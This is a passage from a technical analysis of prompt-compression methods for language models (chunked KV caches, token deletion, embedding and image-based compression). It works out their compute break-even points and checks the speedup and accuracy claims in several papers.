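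But splitting removes connections between chunks. If one chunk ends with "the merger" and the next begins with "it", the model computes the keys and values of "it" without access to the words that show what "it" refers to. Lin and colleagues argue that these connections matter little when the prompt consists of search engine passages, because the passages are mostly unrelated and there is almost no attention between them.

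Experiments in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) suggest that the connections matter more than this. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on past conversations, encyclopedia passages and software documentation, using only questions that the models answered correctly after normal prefill but not without the prompt. When the models processed the chunks independently, they failed on 19 to 100 percent of these questions, depending on the model and dataset.

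The losses were usually larger when the other chunks resembled the one with the answer. With encyclopedia passages, the models often gave a name or number from a wrong passage. But even when Peng and colleagues replaced the other chunks with unrelated prose from Thoreau's *Walden*, the models failed on 11 to 92 percent of the questions. Another model, trained to process documents as independent blocks, still failed on 60 percent of the questions in one encyclopedia dataset.

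These percentages somewhat overstate the harm, because the test left out questions that splitting might have helped the models answer. The prompts also weren't very long. The median was about 4,600 tokens for the encyclopedia prompts in one dataset and about 12,000 for the conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, splitting could save at most 8 percent of the prefill FLOPs at the first length and 18 percent at the second. The main advantage of independent chunks is that a server can store their caches and reuse them in other prompts.

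Some of the damage can be repaired. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) points out that each chunk numbers its tokens from zero, so their positions are wrong once the system joins the caches, and proposes recomputing some of the tokens. Peng and colleagues had already corrected the positions in their tests, so the losses they measured have other causes. They found that recomputing only the chunk with the answer, about 3 percent of the prompt in the encyclopedia and documentation tests, worked better than recomputing 5 percent of the tokens, selected from across the prompt. But the system first has to find that chunk, and a standard search model ranked it first for only 36 to 64 percent of the questions. A system that could find it reliably could often drop the other chunks and save far more computation.

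Another way to split a prompt is to send each chunk as a separate request and combine the resulting notes in a final request. If four requests each produce 500 tokens of notes on a quarter of the report, and a fifth turns the notes into a 200-token paragraph, the total is about 17.9 quadrillion FLOPs. This is slightly more than for joined caches, and the final request includes only the notes.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies three sources of error in this method: information that depends on several chunks, mistakes within a chunk, and mistakes in combining the answers. Good instructions can prevent some of these errors. For example, to find the second-smallest number in a long list, each request must return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because the two smallest in the whole list might be in the same chunk.

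Splitting a prompt into chunks can even improve accuracy if a model makes many more mistakes on long prompts than on short ones. In several tests with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, weaker models that worked on chunks did better than GPT-4o did with the whole text. GPT-4o is from 2024, and newer models handle long prompts much better, so splitting probably improves accuracy only at greater lengths now.

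## Removing words and sentences from the prompt

The simplest way to shorten a prompt is to delete part of it. The result is ordinary text or a subset of the original tokens, so an existing model can use it without retraining. But a program has to process the whole prompt to choose what to delete, which also takes time.

### Deleting predictable words

LLMLingua, a method from 2023, shortens a prompt by deleting words that the large model could guess. According to *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues, 2026), it uses a small language model to measure how predictable each token is from the text before it, then deletes the tokens that carry the least information. A token with a probability of 98 percent carries about 0.03 bits, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10 bits.

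Removing words might shorten "The board rejected the merger because it would have raised debt" to "board rejected merger would raised debt". A large model can usually work out the meaning. Without "would", the sentence reads as if the merger did raise debt.

LLMLingua works through the prompt one segment at a time. A variant, LongLLMLingua, also takes the user's question into account. LLMLingua-2 replaces the language model with a classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token to predict whether to keep it. The classifier was trained to imitate GPT-4's choices on English meeting transcripts. LLMLingua-2 processes all the tokens in a chunk at once, and because it splits long prompts into short chunks, its FLOPs grow only in proportion to the prompt's length.

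### Keeping whole sentences

Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026), in *EFFCOMP*, delete whole sentences instead, which leaves the remaining text grammatical. Their method is for answering questions from search results and works in two steps:

1. A small model called a reranker scores each of 30 retrieved documents for relevance to the question and keeps the best ten.
2. A second small model, with about 149 million parameters, looks at the question and all the sentences in those ten documents and decides which sentences to keep.

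The second model learned in two phases. It first learned to find sentences that contain the answer. It then received rewards when a large model answered correctly from the sentences the second model had kept, with a small bonus for keeping fewer. The second phase matters for questions that need several facts. For example, to find out who directed a film in which a certain actor appeared, the large model needs the sentence that names the film, even though that sentence doesn't contain the answer. After both phases, the second model kept 91 percent of the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary, compared with 76 percent after the first phase alone.

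### Letting a small model choose for a large one

Speculative prefill doesn't produce a shorter text. A small model selects tokens, and the large model runs prefill on only those. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Speculative Prefill*, use Llama 3.1 8B to choose tokens for the 70B and 405B models of the same family:

1. The small model processes the whole prompt and, in one version, writes eight tokens of an answer.
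2. For each prompt token, the program records how much attention the small model paid to it from the end of the prompt and from those eight tokens.
3. It averages these scores over short stretches of text and keeps the highest-scoring stretches.
4. The large model processes the selected tokens, with their original position numbers.

The eight extra tokens help because attention from the last prompt token alone favours the beginning and end of the prompt. *CLAA* (2026), which compares several ways of ranking tokens, also uses eight.

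This method needs access to the software that runs the large model, so customers of a commercial service can't add it themselves. A provider can also use the small model for speculative decoding, in which it drafts output tokens and the large model checks them. *D3D* (2026) tests using one small model for both jobs.

### The break-even rule in FLOPs

Compression saves computation only if

compressor's cost < prefill cost of the full prompt − prefill cost of the shorter prompt

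For prompts well below the crossover length n*, prefill FLOPs are nearly proportional to the number of tokens. If the compressor applies N_c parameters to every token once, the rule becomes

N_c < N(1 − 1/r)

At r = 4, the compressor can therefore have up to three quarters as many active parameters as the large model. Most compressors are far smaller. Shortening the 100,000-token report to a quarter of its length saves 22.7 quadrillion FLOPs in the 70-billion-parameter model. LLMLingua-2's classifier, which has about 300 million parameters in its layers, would use about 0.06 quadrillion FLOPs. The original LLMLingua, running on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, would use at least 1.3 quadrillion. Both would use far less compute than they save. If the large model also had only 7 billion parameters, however, the original LLMLingua would use as much compute on a short prompt as it could ever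 save.

To get the overall speedup, let c be the compressor's cost as a share of the full prefill, and let R be the factor by which prefill shrinks. The speedup is then

1/(c + 1/R)

Liu and colleagues calculate that their small model uses 14.2 percent as many FLOPs as the 70B model and 3.0 percent as many as the 405B model. If the 70B model processes a tenth of the tokens, the speedup is 1/(0.142 + 0.1), or 4.1. The table compares speedups calculated this way with times to first token measured on eight H200s for 16 prompts of 32K tokens each.

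| Large model | Tokens kept | Calculated speedup | Measured | Measured with eight extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 10% | 4.12 | 3.67 | 3.02 |
| 70B | 30% | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.00 |
| 405B | 10% | 7.72 | 7.66 | 6.76 |
| 405B | 30% | 3.03 | 3.21 | 3.03 |

The calculation predicts the measurements well because prefill is compute-bound with this many tokens. Two measured values are above the supposed maximum because the calculation assumes that all of the large model's FLOPs fall in proportion to the number of tokens, but attention FLOPs fall faster.

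A small model uses more compute relative to a large one as the prompt gets longer. The 8B model has about a ninth of the 70B model's parameters, but its number of layers times its attention width is a fifth as large. For extremely long prompts, where attention dominates the compute, the ratio c therefore approaches 20 percent, and the speedup can't exceed 5x no matter how few tokens the large model processes.

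### The same rule in seconds

Tungsununtham and colleagues measured FLOPs and seconds for several compressors on an A100. The large model, Gemma 2 9B, answered questions from 30 documents (roughly 4,000 tokens) in at most ten tokens. Processing the full prompt takes about 70 trillion FLOPs by the prefill formula. The reading time in the table includes the time spent writing the short answer.

| Method | Compressor, trillion FLOPs | Compressor, seconds | Reading, seconds | Total, seconds |
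|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | – | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| EffComp, fastest version | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 3.3 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| DAC | 35.2 | 1.46 | 0.79 | 2.25 |
| LongLLMLingua | 252.2 | 2.31 | 0.90 | 3.21 |
| CompAct | 65.3 | 16.30 | 0.72 | 17.02 |

LongLLMLingua fails the rule in both FLOPs and seconds, and it uses more than three times as many FLOPs as the prefill it is meant to shorten. DAC, which scores tokens with a small language model, passes in FLOPs but fails in seconds. CompAct roughly breaks even in FLOPs but makes the user wait nine times as long. It uses about a quarter as many FLOPs as LongLLMLingua but takes seven times as long, because it writes summaries and decoding them is limited by memory bandwidth.

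EffComp reduces total time, including compression, by 53.3 percent. It shortens the documents by a factor of nearly 40, but reading becomes only 2.2 times faster. Even with methods that delete more text, about 0.7 seconds remain, probably because of fixed delays and the time to write the answer. Compression could therefore save at most about 1.1 seconds here, so a compressor that takes longer than that would increase the total time.

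The reader model was also slow. In Jo and colleagues' test of ordinary prefill, an A100 reached about 200 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, 70 trillion FLOPs take only 0.35 seconds. EffComp would still save time, but the 0.28 seconds LLMLingua-2 takes would use up nearly all of the saving.

### Testing the published speedups

LLMLingua reports speedups of up to 5.7 times, LongLLMLingua up to 2.6 times and LLMLingua-2 up to 2.9 times. Kummer and colleagues considered the details behind these figures sparse and tested such gains under realistic conditions in more than 30,000 runs.

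They ran the compressors on an A100, on a GTX 1080 Ti (an older gaming card) and on an Apple laptop with an M1 Pro chip. The large models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's commercial models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. For the open models, they compared Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library, with vLLM and TGI, two programs built for serving models efficiently. In the end-to-end tests, prompts had 100 to 16,000 tokens and answers had 1 to 100. The table shows the effect of LLMLingua-2 on time to first token, including the time for compression. A value below 1 means compression made the wait longer.

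| Large model and software | Prompts | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Transformers | over 2,000 tokens, r of 5 or more | 3 to 4 |
| Mistral 7B, vLLM | up to 4,000 tokens, r up to 5 | below 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, vLLM | up to 1,000 tokens | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, vLLM | 16,000 tokens | up to 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TGI | best case | up to 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini | long prompts | sometimes below 0.5 |

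The main result is an end-to-end gain of up to 18 percent. This figure covers the whole request, while a speedup of 1.4 applies only to the wait for the first token, which it shortens by 29 percent. Writing the rest of the answer takes about as long as before. If that takes 60 percent as long as the original prefill, the saving over the whole request is 18 percent. The speedups of 3 to 4 come from a library that processes prompts slowly, which leaves more time to save. Slow baselines may also explain much of the originally published gains.

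The compressor's speed accounts for most of the losses. LLMLingua-2 took up to about three seconds for 48,000 tokens, or about 60 microseconds per token, and its time grew in proportion to length. Mistral 7B uses about 14 billion FLOPs per token, which take an A100 about 70 microseconds at the speed in Jo and colleagues' test. Compressing a fairly short prompt fivefold therefore saves about 56 microseconds per original token but takes about 60.

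A similar calculation may explain why the 70B model gained so little. LLMLingua-2 takes about one second to compress 16,000 tokens, and by the formula, fivefold compression reduces prefill compute by a factor of 5.6. If the total speedup was 1.4, the original prefill took only about 1.9 seconds. One A100 would take at least eight seconds at 16-bit precision, so the model probably ran on several. Adding chips speeds up prefill but not the compressor, which reduces the benefit of compression.

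The original LLMLingua was about seven times slower than LLMLingua-2. At 48,000 tokens it took up to 21 seconds, 13 of which went to steps outside the language model that the program carries out one after another. Kummer and colleagues also attribute most of LLMLingua-2's time to sequential steps, and put the classifier's own time at 0.01 to 0.03 seconds. That is too low, because the arithmetic for 48,000 tokens would take an A100 at least 0.09 seconds with 16-bit numbers and about 1.5 seconds with 32-bit numbers. The timer probably missed work that the chip was still doing, so the split between the classifier and the other steps is unreliable, although the total should be right.

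All these tests ran one request at a time, so they couldn't measure how a shorter prompt frees the chips on a busy server for other users. Liu and colleagues found that keeping only 10 percent of the tokens with speculative prefill let a server for the 405B model handle up to seven times as many requests per second.

The large models in the study are also old, but compression isn't necessarily more attractive with newer ones. According to Epoch AI's fits, GPT-5.6 Terra begins to respond to a 100,000-token prompt after about 1.3 seconds and Claude Sonnet 5 after about 1.8. At 60 microseconds per token, LLMLingua-2 would need six seconds just to shorten the prompt. Even GPT-6 Astra, the slowest of the five models in those fits, needs only about 29 seconds for 900,000 tokens, while the compressor would need 54. Users of LLMLingua-2 with these models might pay less for input but would wait longer,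 unless the compressor became much faster.

### A speedup that leaves out the compressor

*PoC* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets developers specify how much quality they will give up instead of how much text to remove. A small model predicts how well the large model will perform at different compression ratios, and LLMLingua-2 then compresses the prompt as far as the quality limit allows.

Llama 3.1 8B took 5,283 milliseconds to process an uncompressed prompt of 32,768 tokens. Compressing the prompt to a fifth of its length cut this to 365 milliseconds (14.5 times faster), and compressing it to a tenth cut it to 147 milliseconds (36 times faster). Zhao and colleagues conclude that these gains vastly outweigh the overhead of prediction and compression, which is "approximately 29 ms per 512-token chunk".

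But the prompt has 64 such chunks. One after another, they take about 1.9 seconds, which changes the result considerably.

| Tokens kept | Large model alone | Speedup without overhead | Total, chunks one after another | Speedup with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.55 s | 1.5 | 5.42 s | 0.97 |
| 50% | 1.56 s | 3.4 | 3.43 s | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.37 s | 14.5 | 2.23 s | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.15 s | 36 | 2.01 s | 2.6 |

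The paper does not state whether the 64 chunks ran one after another or in batches. Keeping a fifth of the tokens would make the whole process about 13 times faster only if all the chunks together took no longer than one, which is unlikely. Kummer and colleagues used LLMLingua-2's default setting, which processes up to 50 chunks together, and their result still implies about two seconds for a prompt of this length. Tungsununtham and colleagues measured 0.28 seconds for about 4,000 tokens, which suggests a similar speed. A total speedup of 2 to 3 is therefore much more plausible than 14.5, and it is close to EffComp's 2.1, which includes the compressor's time.

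Even that may be too favourable, because the uncompressed prompt took unusually long. A curve with one term proportional to prompt length and another proportional to its square fits all of the paper's reading times to within 15 milliseconds. The squared term accounts for 4.3 of the full prompt's 5.3 seconds, although attention accounts for only 38 percent of the FLOPs. Attention apparently ran at about a seventh of the speed of the weight matrices, far slower than it would with a good modern program. If both had run at the speed of the weight matrices, the full prompt would have taken about 1.6 seconds, less than the compressor needs.

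### How much text can go

Kummer and colleagues also tested answers on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. They used LLMLingua-2 to shorten prompts to 3,000 tokens, an average compression ratio of about 3.7, and the effect on the answers depended heavily on the task.

Summaries stayed about as good even when the input was compressed 5.7 times. When models answered questions about documents, the larger ones lost some accuracy. Mistral 7B sometimes improved, but only because the full documents exceeded its 8,000-token limit and compression made them fit. In a task that asks which numbered paragraph matches a description, accuracy sometimes fell below 50 percent because the compressor had removed the paragraph numbers. Accuracy fell by up to 52 percent on two tasks in which the model learns categories from examples in the prompt.

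The detailed results for code are less reassuring than the paper's abstract, which calls quality "statistically unchanged." In one code task, quality fell significantly although the compressor removed less than a third of the text. In another, quality held steady, but the models did just as well when the text that the compressor had shortened was left out entirely.

*Lost in Compression* (Lukauskas, 2026) tested whether deletion works outside English, using the same 300 reading questions in ten languages. It measured how much of the accuracy gained from a passage remained after compression. For example, GPT-5.4-mini answered 97.0 percent of the English questions correctly with the full passage, 70.3 percent with no passage, and 85.7 percent after LLMLingua-2 was set to keep a third of the passage. The full passage therefore added 26.7 points and the compressed one 15.4, or 58 percent as much.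 The table gives this share for GPT-5.4-mini and then for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Language | Three quarters kept | Half kept | A third kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% / 95% | 74% / 82% | 57% / 62% |
| Polish | 91% / 84% | 58% / 54% | 41% / 18% |
| Lithuanian | 82% / 82% | 39% / 51% | 10% / 24% |
| Arabic | 81% / 88% | 52% / 69% | 16% / 29% |
| Chinese | 62% / 73% | 20% / 46% | −3% / 26% |

A negative value means that the model did worse with the compressed passage than with none. Lukauskas sets the limit for safe compression at 80 percent of the value and concludes that passages can be compressed by a ratio of about 2 in English and about 1.3 or less in the other nine languages. The English figure holds only for Claude Haiku 4.5. With GPT-5.4-mini, halving an English passage falls below the limit. Chinese passages fall below it at every ratio he tested, with both models.

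A compression ratio of 2 would reduce prefill FLOPs for the 100,000-token report by a factor of 2.6 in the 70-billion-parameter model, and a ratio of 1.3 would reduce them by a factor of only 1.5. The compression ratios may not be exactly the same for the report, because his texts had at most about 3,000 tokens.

The English training data seem to be responsible for much of the gap between languages. Words that an English-trained classifier treats as unimportant can carry essential grammar in other languages, such as the small words in Chinese that mark the object of a verb. XProvence, a compressor trained on 16 languages, showed no such gap with GPT-5.4-mini. But a later version, trained on translated text, deleted the entire passage for 92 percent of the Chinese questions at its more aggressive setting, without warning. The newer GPT-5.6-luna did no better than GPT-5.4-mini with compressed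 text in other languages, since no model can recover facts missing from the prompt.

A compressor can reach much higher ratios when it is given the question and most of the text is irrelevant. EffComp's fastest version shortened search results by a factor of 38.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.6 to 35.8 percent. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar test, it shortened them by a factor of 19.3, and accuracy fell from 29.1 to 25.8 percent. But text selected for one question may be useless for the next. Liu and colleagues warn that speculative prefill can fail in longer conversations for this reason.

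Their average results also hide some losses. With a tenth of the tokens, the 70B model's average score on LongBench fell only from 53.6 to 52.7, but that average includes an 11-point gain on code completion. Without code, the average fell from 53.8 to 50.6. LLMLingua, at about the same ratio, lowered the average including code to 29.9.

For some tasks, little of the prompt can be deleted because the answer depends on the whole text. On RULER prompts of 16K tokens, keeping only a tenth of the tokens barely changed the 70B model's score for finding a particular fact, from 99.8 to 99.5, but lowered its score for identifying the most common words from 97.8 to 78.5.

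## Replacing text with embeddings or images

The model converts every token into a vector before its first layer. Deleting words from the prompt reduces the number of vectors, but each one still represents a single token. Another program can instead supply vectors that each represent many tokens.

One vector has room for the information in many tokens. In Meta's LLaMA-2-7B (2023), each token is one of 32,000 possibilities, which takes about 15 bits to specify. Its vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or more than 65,000 bits. Lin and colleagues cite Kuratov and colleagues (2025), who packed up to 1,500 tokens into one vector with little loss. The difficulty is producing such vectors with little computation and getting a large model to use them.

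### One vector per chunk

Lin and colleagues developed REFRAG at Meta for questions that a model answers from search results. It works as follows:

1. Split the retrieved text into chunks of k tokens, for example 16.
2. Run each chunk separately through a small model, RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters and produces one vector per chunk.
3. Convert each vector to the length that the large model uses, with a small two-layer network called the projection.
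4. Let a learned policy choose a few important chunks and replace their vectors with the original tokens.
5. Feed the question's tokens, the chunk vectors and the expanded chunks to the large model, which writes the answer.

With k = 16 tokens per vector, the sentence "The board rejected the merger because it would have raised debt" fits into a single vector, with room for a few more tokens.

The policy in step 4 is a small transformer that looks only at the chunk vectors. It learns by trial and error, with a higher reward when the large model predicts the following text better. Expanding chunks reduces compression quickly, because each expanded chunk takes up k positions instead of one. If the policy expands a share p of the chunks, the compression ratio is

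k/(1 − p + kp)

At k = 16, expanding a tenth of the chunks lowers the ratio from 16 to 6.4. Expanding one chunk in 15 lowers it to 8, and Lin and colleagues found that this works better than compressing everything with k = 8. Keeping a few passages in full apparently helps more than compressing every passage less.

### The 30.85-times speedup

REFRAG's best-known result is a time to first token 30.85 times shorter than with the full text. This is for LLaMA-2-7B with k = 32, on a single A100 handling one request at a time, with the chunk vectors already stored. The paper also gives 30.75 and 32.99 for what seems to be the same comparison. With k = 16 and a context of 16,384 tokens, the speedup is 16.53 with stored vectors and 8.59 if the system has to compute them first.

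These timings probably include no expanded chunks. With a tenth of the chunks expanded at k = 16, prefill FLOPs would fall only about eightfold, so a 16.53-fold speedup would be very unlikely.

Lin and colleagues also derive a theoretical speedup. For a context of s tokens and token vectors of length d, they count 24d² FLOPs per token and layer for the weight matrices and 4ds for attention. Adding these up for s tokens, and dividing by the same sum for s/k vectors, gives

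k²(6ds + s²)/(6dsk + s²)

In LLaMA-2-7B, d is 4,096, so 16,384 tokens is 4d. For k = 16, the formula gives 256 × 40/400, or 25.6, which is well above k but only a tenth of k² (256). Even at 393,000 tokens, the formula gives 136.

Even 25.6 is too high, because the paper's count includes the pairs of tokens that the mask rules out. The table also gives the prediction without those pairs, along with figures for k = 32, which assume that the context was equally long in that test.

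| k | Paper's formula | Without the ruled-out pairs | Measured with stored vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 16.53 |
| 32 | 52.2 | 42.2 | 30.85 to 32.99 |

A small fixed delay could explain the remaining gap. At about 200 trillion FLOP/s, the speed an A100 reached in Jo and colleagues' test, the full context would take 1.4 seconds and the 1,024 vectors that replace it would take 68 milliseconds. The measured speedup of 16.53 for k = 16 implies about 86 milliseconds for the vectors, which is 18 milliseconds longer. For k = 32, the difference is roughly 10 milliseconds. Starting the programs on the chip and processing the question could take that long, and chips also tend to run less efficiently on short inputs.

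### What "no loss in perplexity" was compared with

The paper's abstract reports the 30.85-times speedup "without loss in perplexity". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. This claim is relative to CEPE, an earlier method for handling long contexts with less computation, not to a model that processes the full text.

The next table gives log-perplexity for the 2,048 tokens that follow a context of 16,384 tokens. LLaMA-32K, a version of LLaMA-2-7B adapted to long inputs, processes the whole context.

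| Model | Scientific papers | Books | Older books (PG19) | Mathematical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 1.174 | 1.939 | 2.041 | 1.081 |
| CEPE | 0.960 | 1.864 | 1.966 | 0.863 |
| REFRAG, k = 32 | 0.969 | 1.852 | 1.955 | 0.880 |
| REFRAG, k = 16 | 0.942 | 1.840 | 1.945 | 0.850 |
| LLaMA-32K, full context | 0.865 | 1.840 | 1.943 | 0.770 |

REFRAG with k = 32 does about as well as CEPE. It keeps 88 percent of the improvement that the full context brings on the two sets of books, but only about 65 percent on scientific and mathematical texts. Its perplexity on those texts is 11 to 12 percent higher than LLaMA-32K's. Compression may hurt more there because exact symbols and definitions matter more.

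The values for books may make REFRAG look better than it is, because Lin and colleagues trained it further on books and scientific papers. With a context of 2,048 tokens and k = 8, it predicts some texts slightly better than the original model does with the full context. Compression can't add information, so this improvement must come from the extra training.

On questions answered from search results, REFRAG's average score over 16 tasks was about the same as that of an ordinary LLaMA model given the same ten passages, and REFRAG produced its first token 5.26 times faster. The two models differed much more on individual tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ordinary model gave exactly the expected answer 30 percent of the time with ten passages, while REFRAG with k = 8 did so only 7 percent of the time with 80 passages.

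### Merging tokens according to the question

REFRAG's encoder doesn't use the question. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COMI*, include it, so that the compressed vectors keep more of what the answer needs. Their method has four main steps:

1. An encoder, itself a language model, processes the whole context and produces one vector per token. The program also averages the question's vectors into one.
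2. The program divides the context into equal segments and scores each by its similarity to the question, minus its similarity to the most similar other part of the context. The subtraction lowers the score of text that repeats something.
3. It makes segments with high scores shorter and those with low scores longer. In one example with 32-token segments, the best segment shrinks to 18 tokens and the worst grows to 39.
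4. It merges each segment into a single vector, giving more weight to tokens that score well by the same measure. The large model receives these vectors and the question.

Tang and colleagues count FLOPs separately for compression and generation. Their formula for compression adds up the work of resizing the segments, merging the tokens and running one extra layer that adapts the merged vectors to the large model. They say resizing and merging take little compute, which is plausible. But the formula omits the encoder's pass over the original context, which probably takes the most compute. That pass takes the same amount of compute whether the program then compresses the text by a factor of 2 or 32.

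The measured times do include the encoder. These are for a compression ratio of 32, in seconds.

| Task | Full prompt | Compression | Generation | Total with COMI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about books and film scripts | 7.04 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 3.27 | 2.2 |
| Summaries of news articles | 8.58 | 0.66 | 3.43 | 4.09 | 2.1 |

The speedups are nearly equal, but different steps limit them. For questions about books, compression takes 84 percent of the remaining time, and the speedup would be 14 times if compression took no time. For summaries, writing the summary takes 84 percent of the time, so removing the compression time would raise the speedup only to 2.5 times.

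COMI loses less accuracy than other methods at this ratio, but it still loses a lot. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model Qwen2-7B answered correctly 49 percent of the time with COMI, 25 percent with the next-best compressor, and 72 percent with the full prompt. COMI had also trained on 20,000 examples from the same dataset, while the model with the full prompt had not.

### Text as an image

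Text can also reach the model as a picture of a page. A model that accepts images cuts each one into small squares called patches. A vision encoder turns these into vectors, or image tokens, which the model processes alongside text tokens. The number of image tokens depends on the size of the image, not on how much text it contains, so smaller print fits more text into each token.

In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tested how far text can be compressed by converting it to images. Their model transcribed pages with about 97 percent precision when each image token stood for up to ten text tokens, and with about 60 percent when each stood for 20.

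Their vision encoder is small enough to count its work by hand. It cuts an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches:

1. The first part has 80 million parameters and processes all 4,096 patches, which takes 0.66 trillion FLOPs. Most of its layers compare only nearby patches, but a few compare all of them, which adds about 0.2 trillion.
2. A small network then merges every 16 patches into one, leaving 256 image tokens.
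3. The second part has 300 million parameters but processes only those 256 tokens, which takes 0.15 trillion FLOPs.

The encoder uses about 1.0 trillion FLOPs per page. At a ratio of 10, a page replaces 2,560 text tokens, so the encoder does as much work per text token as a language model with 0.2 billion parameters. Whether this matters depends on the model that reads the encoder's output. The table lists the weight-matrix FLOPs for one such page, in trillions.

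| Language model | Reading the text | Encoding the image | Reading the image tokens | Overall factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR's own, 0.57 billion active parameters | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| The 70-billion-parameter model | 355 | 1.0 | 35.5 | 9.7 |

The 100,000-token report would fill 39 such pages. Encoding them takes about 0.04 quadrillion FLOPs, compared with 27 quadrillion for ordinary prefill in the 70-billion-parameter model. If the large model could work with text this dense, total FLOPs, including the encoder's, would fall by a factor of about 17.

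### How dense the text can be

Transcribing a page is easier than answering questions about a long document. *Glyph* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read text rendered as images, and used an automatic search to find the best font, spacing and resolution. It reports 3 to 4 times compression with accuracy similar to that of text models of the same size, and prefill up to 4.8 times faster. On the RULER benchmark, accuracy depended heavily on the resolution.

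| Dots per inch | Average compression ratio | RULER score |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.0 | 72.2 |
| 96 | 2.2 | 91.2 |
| 120 | 1.2 | 94.7 |

Comparable text models scored 86 to 89 percent, so Glyph beat them at a ratio of 2.2 but did much worse at 4.0. These scores exclude a task with long random strings of letters and digits, which even the strongest vision models often copy incorrectly.

Later methods vary which text they render as images. *Global Context Compression with Interleaved Vision-Text Transformation* (2026) also replaces the model's own earlier output with images. At fourfold compression, it reports using 74 percent fewer FLOPs and producing the first token three times faster. *VTC-R1* (2026) applies rendering to problems that need long reasoning. *RAGOCR* (2026) criticises earlier methods for compressing all text equally or by position, regardless of the question.

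General-purpose models lose accuracy at much lower compression levels than specially trained ones. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (Ge, 2026) tested four recent models on 2,086 multiple-choice questions about articles of roughly 5,900 tokens, using a font size for each model that kept accuracy reasonably high.

| Model | Compression ratio | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with images | Output length, images relative to text |
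|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.13 | 91.7% | 87.0% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.36 | 92.7% | 88.2% | 2.1 times |
| Kimi K3 | 1.78 | 94.7% | 92.5% | 2.1 times |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.97 | 93.9% | 91.2% | 2.5 times |

The models also reason for longer when they get images, which Ge calls a "decode tax". The print was legible to Kimi K3, which transcribed the same images with 99.8 percent of the words correct. When Ge gave it that transcript as text, its accuracy and reasoning length returned almost exactly to normal. So the image tokens contain the information, but the model uses it less reliably than it uses text. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) likewise cites benchmarks showing that good transcription doesn't guarantee good performance on other tasks.

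Replacing text with images can reduce accuracy more when documents are longer. On RULER questions with 128K tokens, it lowered Kimi K3's score from 96.0 to 77.7, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's only from 93.3 to 90.7.

### Fewer tokens but no shorter wait

In Ge's first timing tests, images made the wait for the first token 2.7 to 2.9 times longer, mainly because of the time spent moving pixels. For Kimi K3, a 128K-token document became 55 megabytes of image files and then 785 megabytes of patches, which the server had to send to every chip. Ge rewrote the software so that the server draws the pages itself from about 70 kilobytes of layout data per page.

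After this change, images and text took about equally long. With 128K tokens, Kimi K3 produced its first token after 17.7 seconds with images and 18.2 with text, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash after 2.74 and 2.89 seconds. The images needed about 1.6 times fewer tokens, which should have cut Kimi K3's wait to roughly 11 seconds. Image encoding and its surrounding steps must therefore take up most of the time the shorter input saves.

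Complete answers took 2.2 times as long with images for both models, because of the extra reasoning. Images can still be cheaper for a customer, since the bill depends on token counts. If w is the price of an output token relative to an input token, and g is the factor by which the output grows, images cost less when

n(1 − 1/r) > wm(g − 1)

The left side is the input saved, and the right side is the price of the extra output, measured in input tokens. For Kimi K3 in the article test, with w = 5 and about 300 output tokens per question, images save about 2,600 input tokens and add output that costs as much as about 1,600 input tokens, so the bill falls by 13 percent. Qwen3.8-27B writes about 700 tokens per question even with text. For this model, images save about 1,600 input tokens but add output that costs as much as 4,000, so the bill rises by 26 percent.

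### When stored vectors pay off

A system can encode a document once and reuse the vectors for many questions, as long as the encoder doesn't take the question as input. This works with REFRAG and image encoders, but not with COMI, which merges the tokens differently for each question. A system using COMI could store the encoder's output and repeat only the merging, but it would have to keep one vector per original token.

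Over u uses, the earlier speedup formula for compressors becomes

1/(c/u + 1/R)

where c is again the compressor's share of full prefill and R is the speedup with stored vectors.

REFRAG's two measurements at k = 16 give c = 1/8.59 − 1/16.53 = 0.056, so encoding takes 5.6 percent as long as full prefill.

| Uses of the same text | Average speedup, encoding included |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 |
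| 5 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 15.1 |
| Unlimited | 16.5 |

Encoding saves compute from the first use, and from the tenth use on it adds less than a tenth to the compute of reading the vectors, averaged over all uses. In general, reaching that one-tenth level takes 10cR uses, where c is the encoding compute as a fraction of full prefill and R is the factor by which the vectors reduce prefill. For page images read by the 70-billion-parameter model, one use is enough, measured in FLOPs. With DeepSeek-OCR's own small language model, it takes about 36 uses. An encoder that uses as much compute as full prefill would need 165 uses at REFRAG's R of 16.5.

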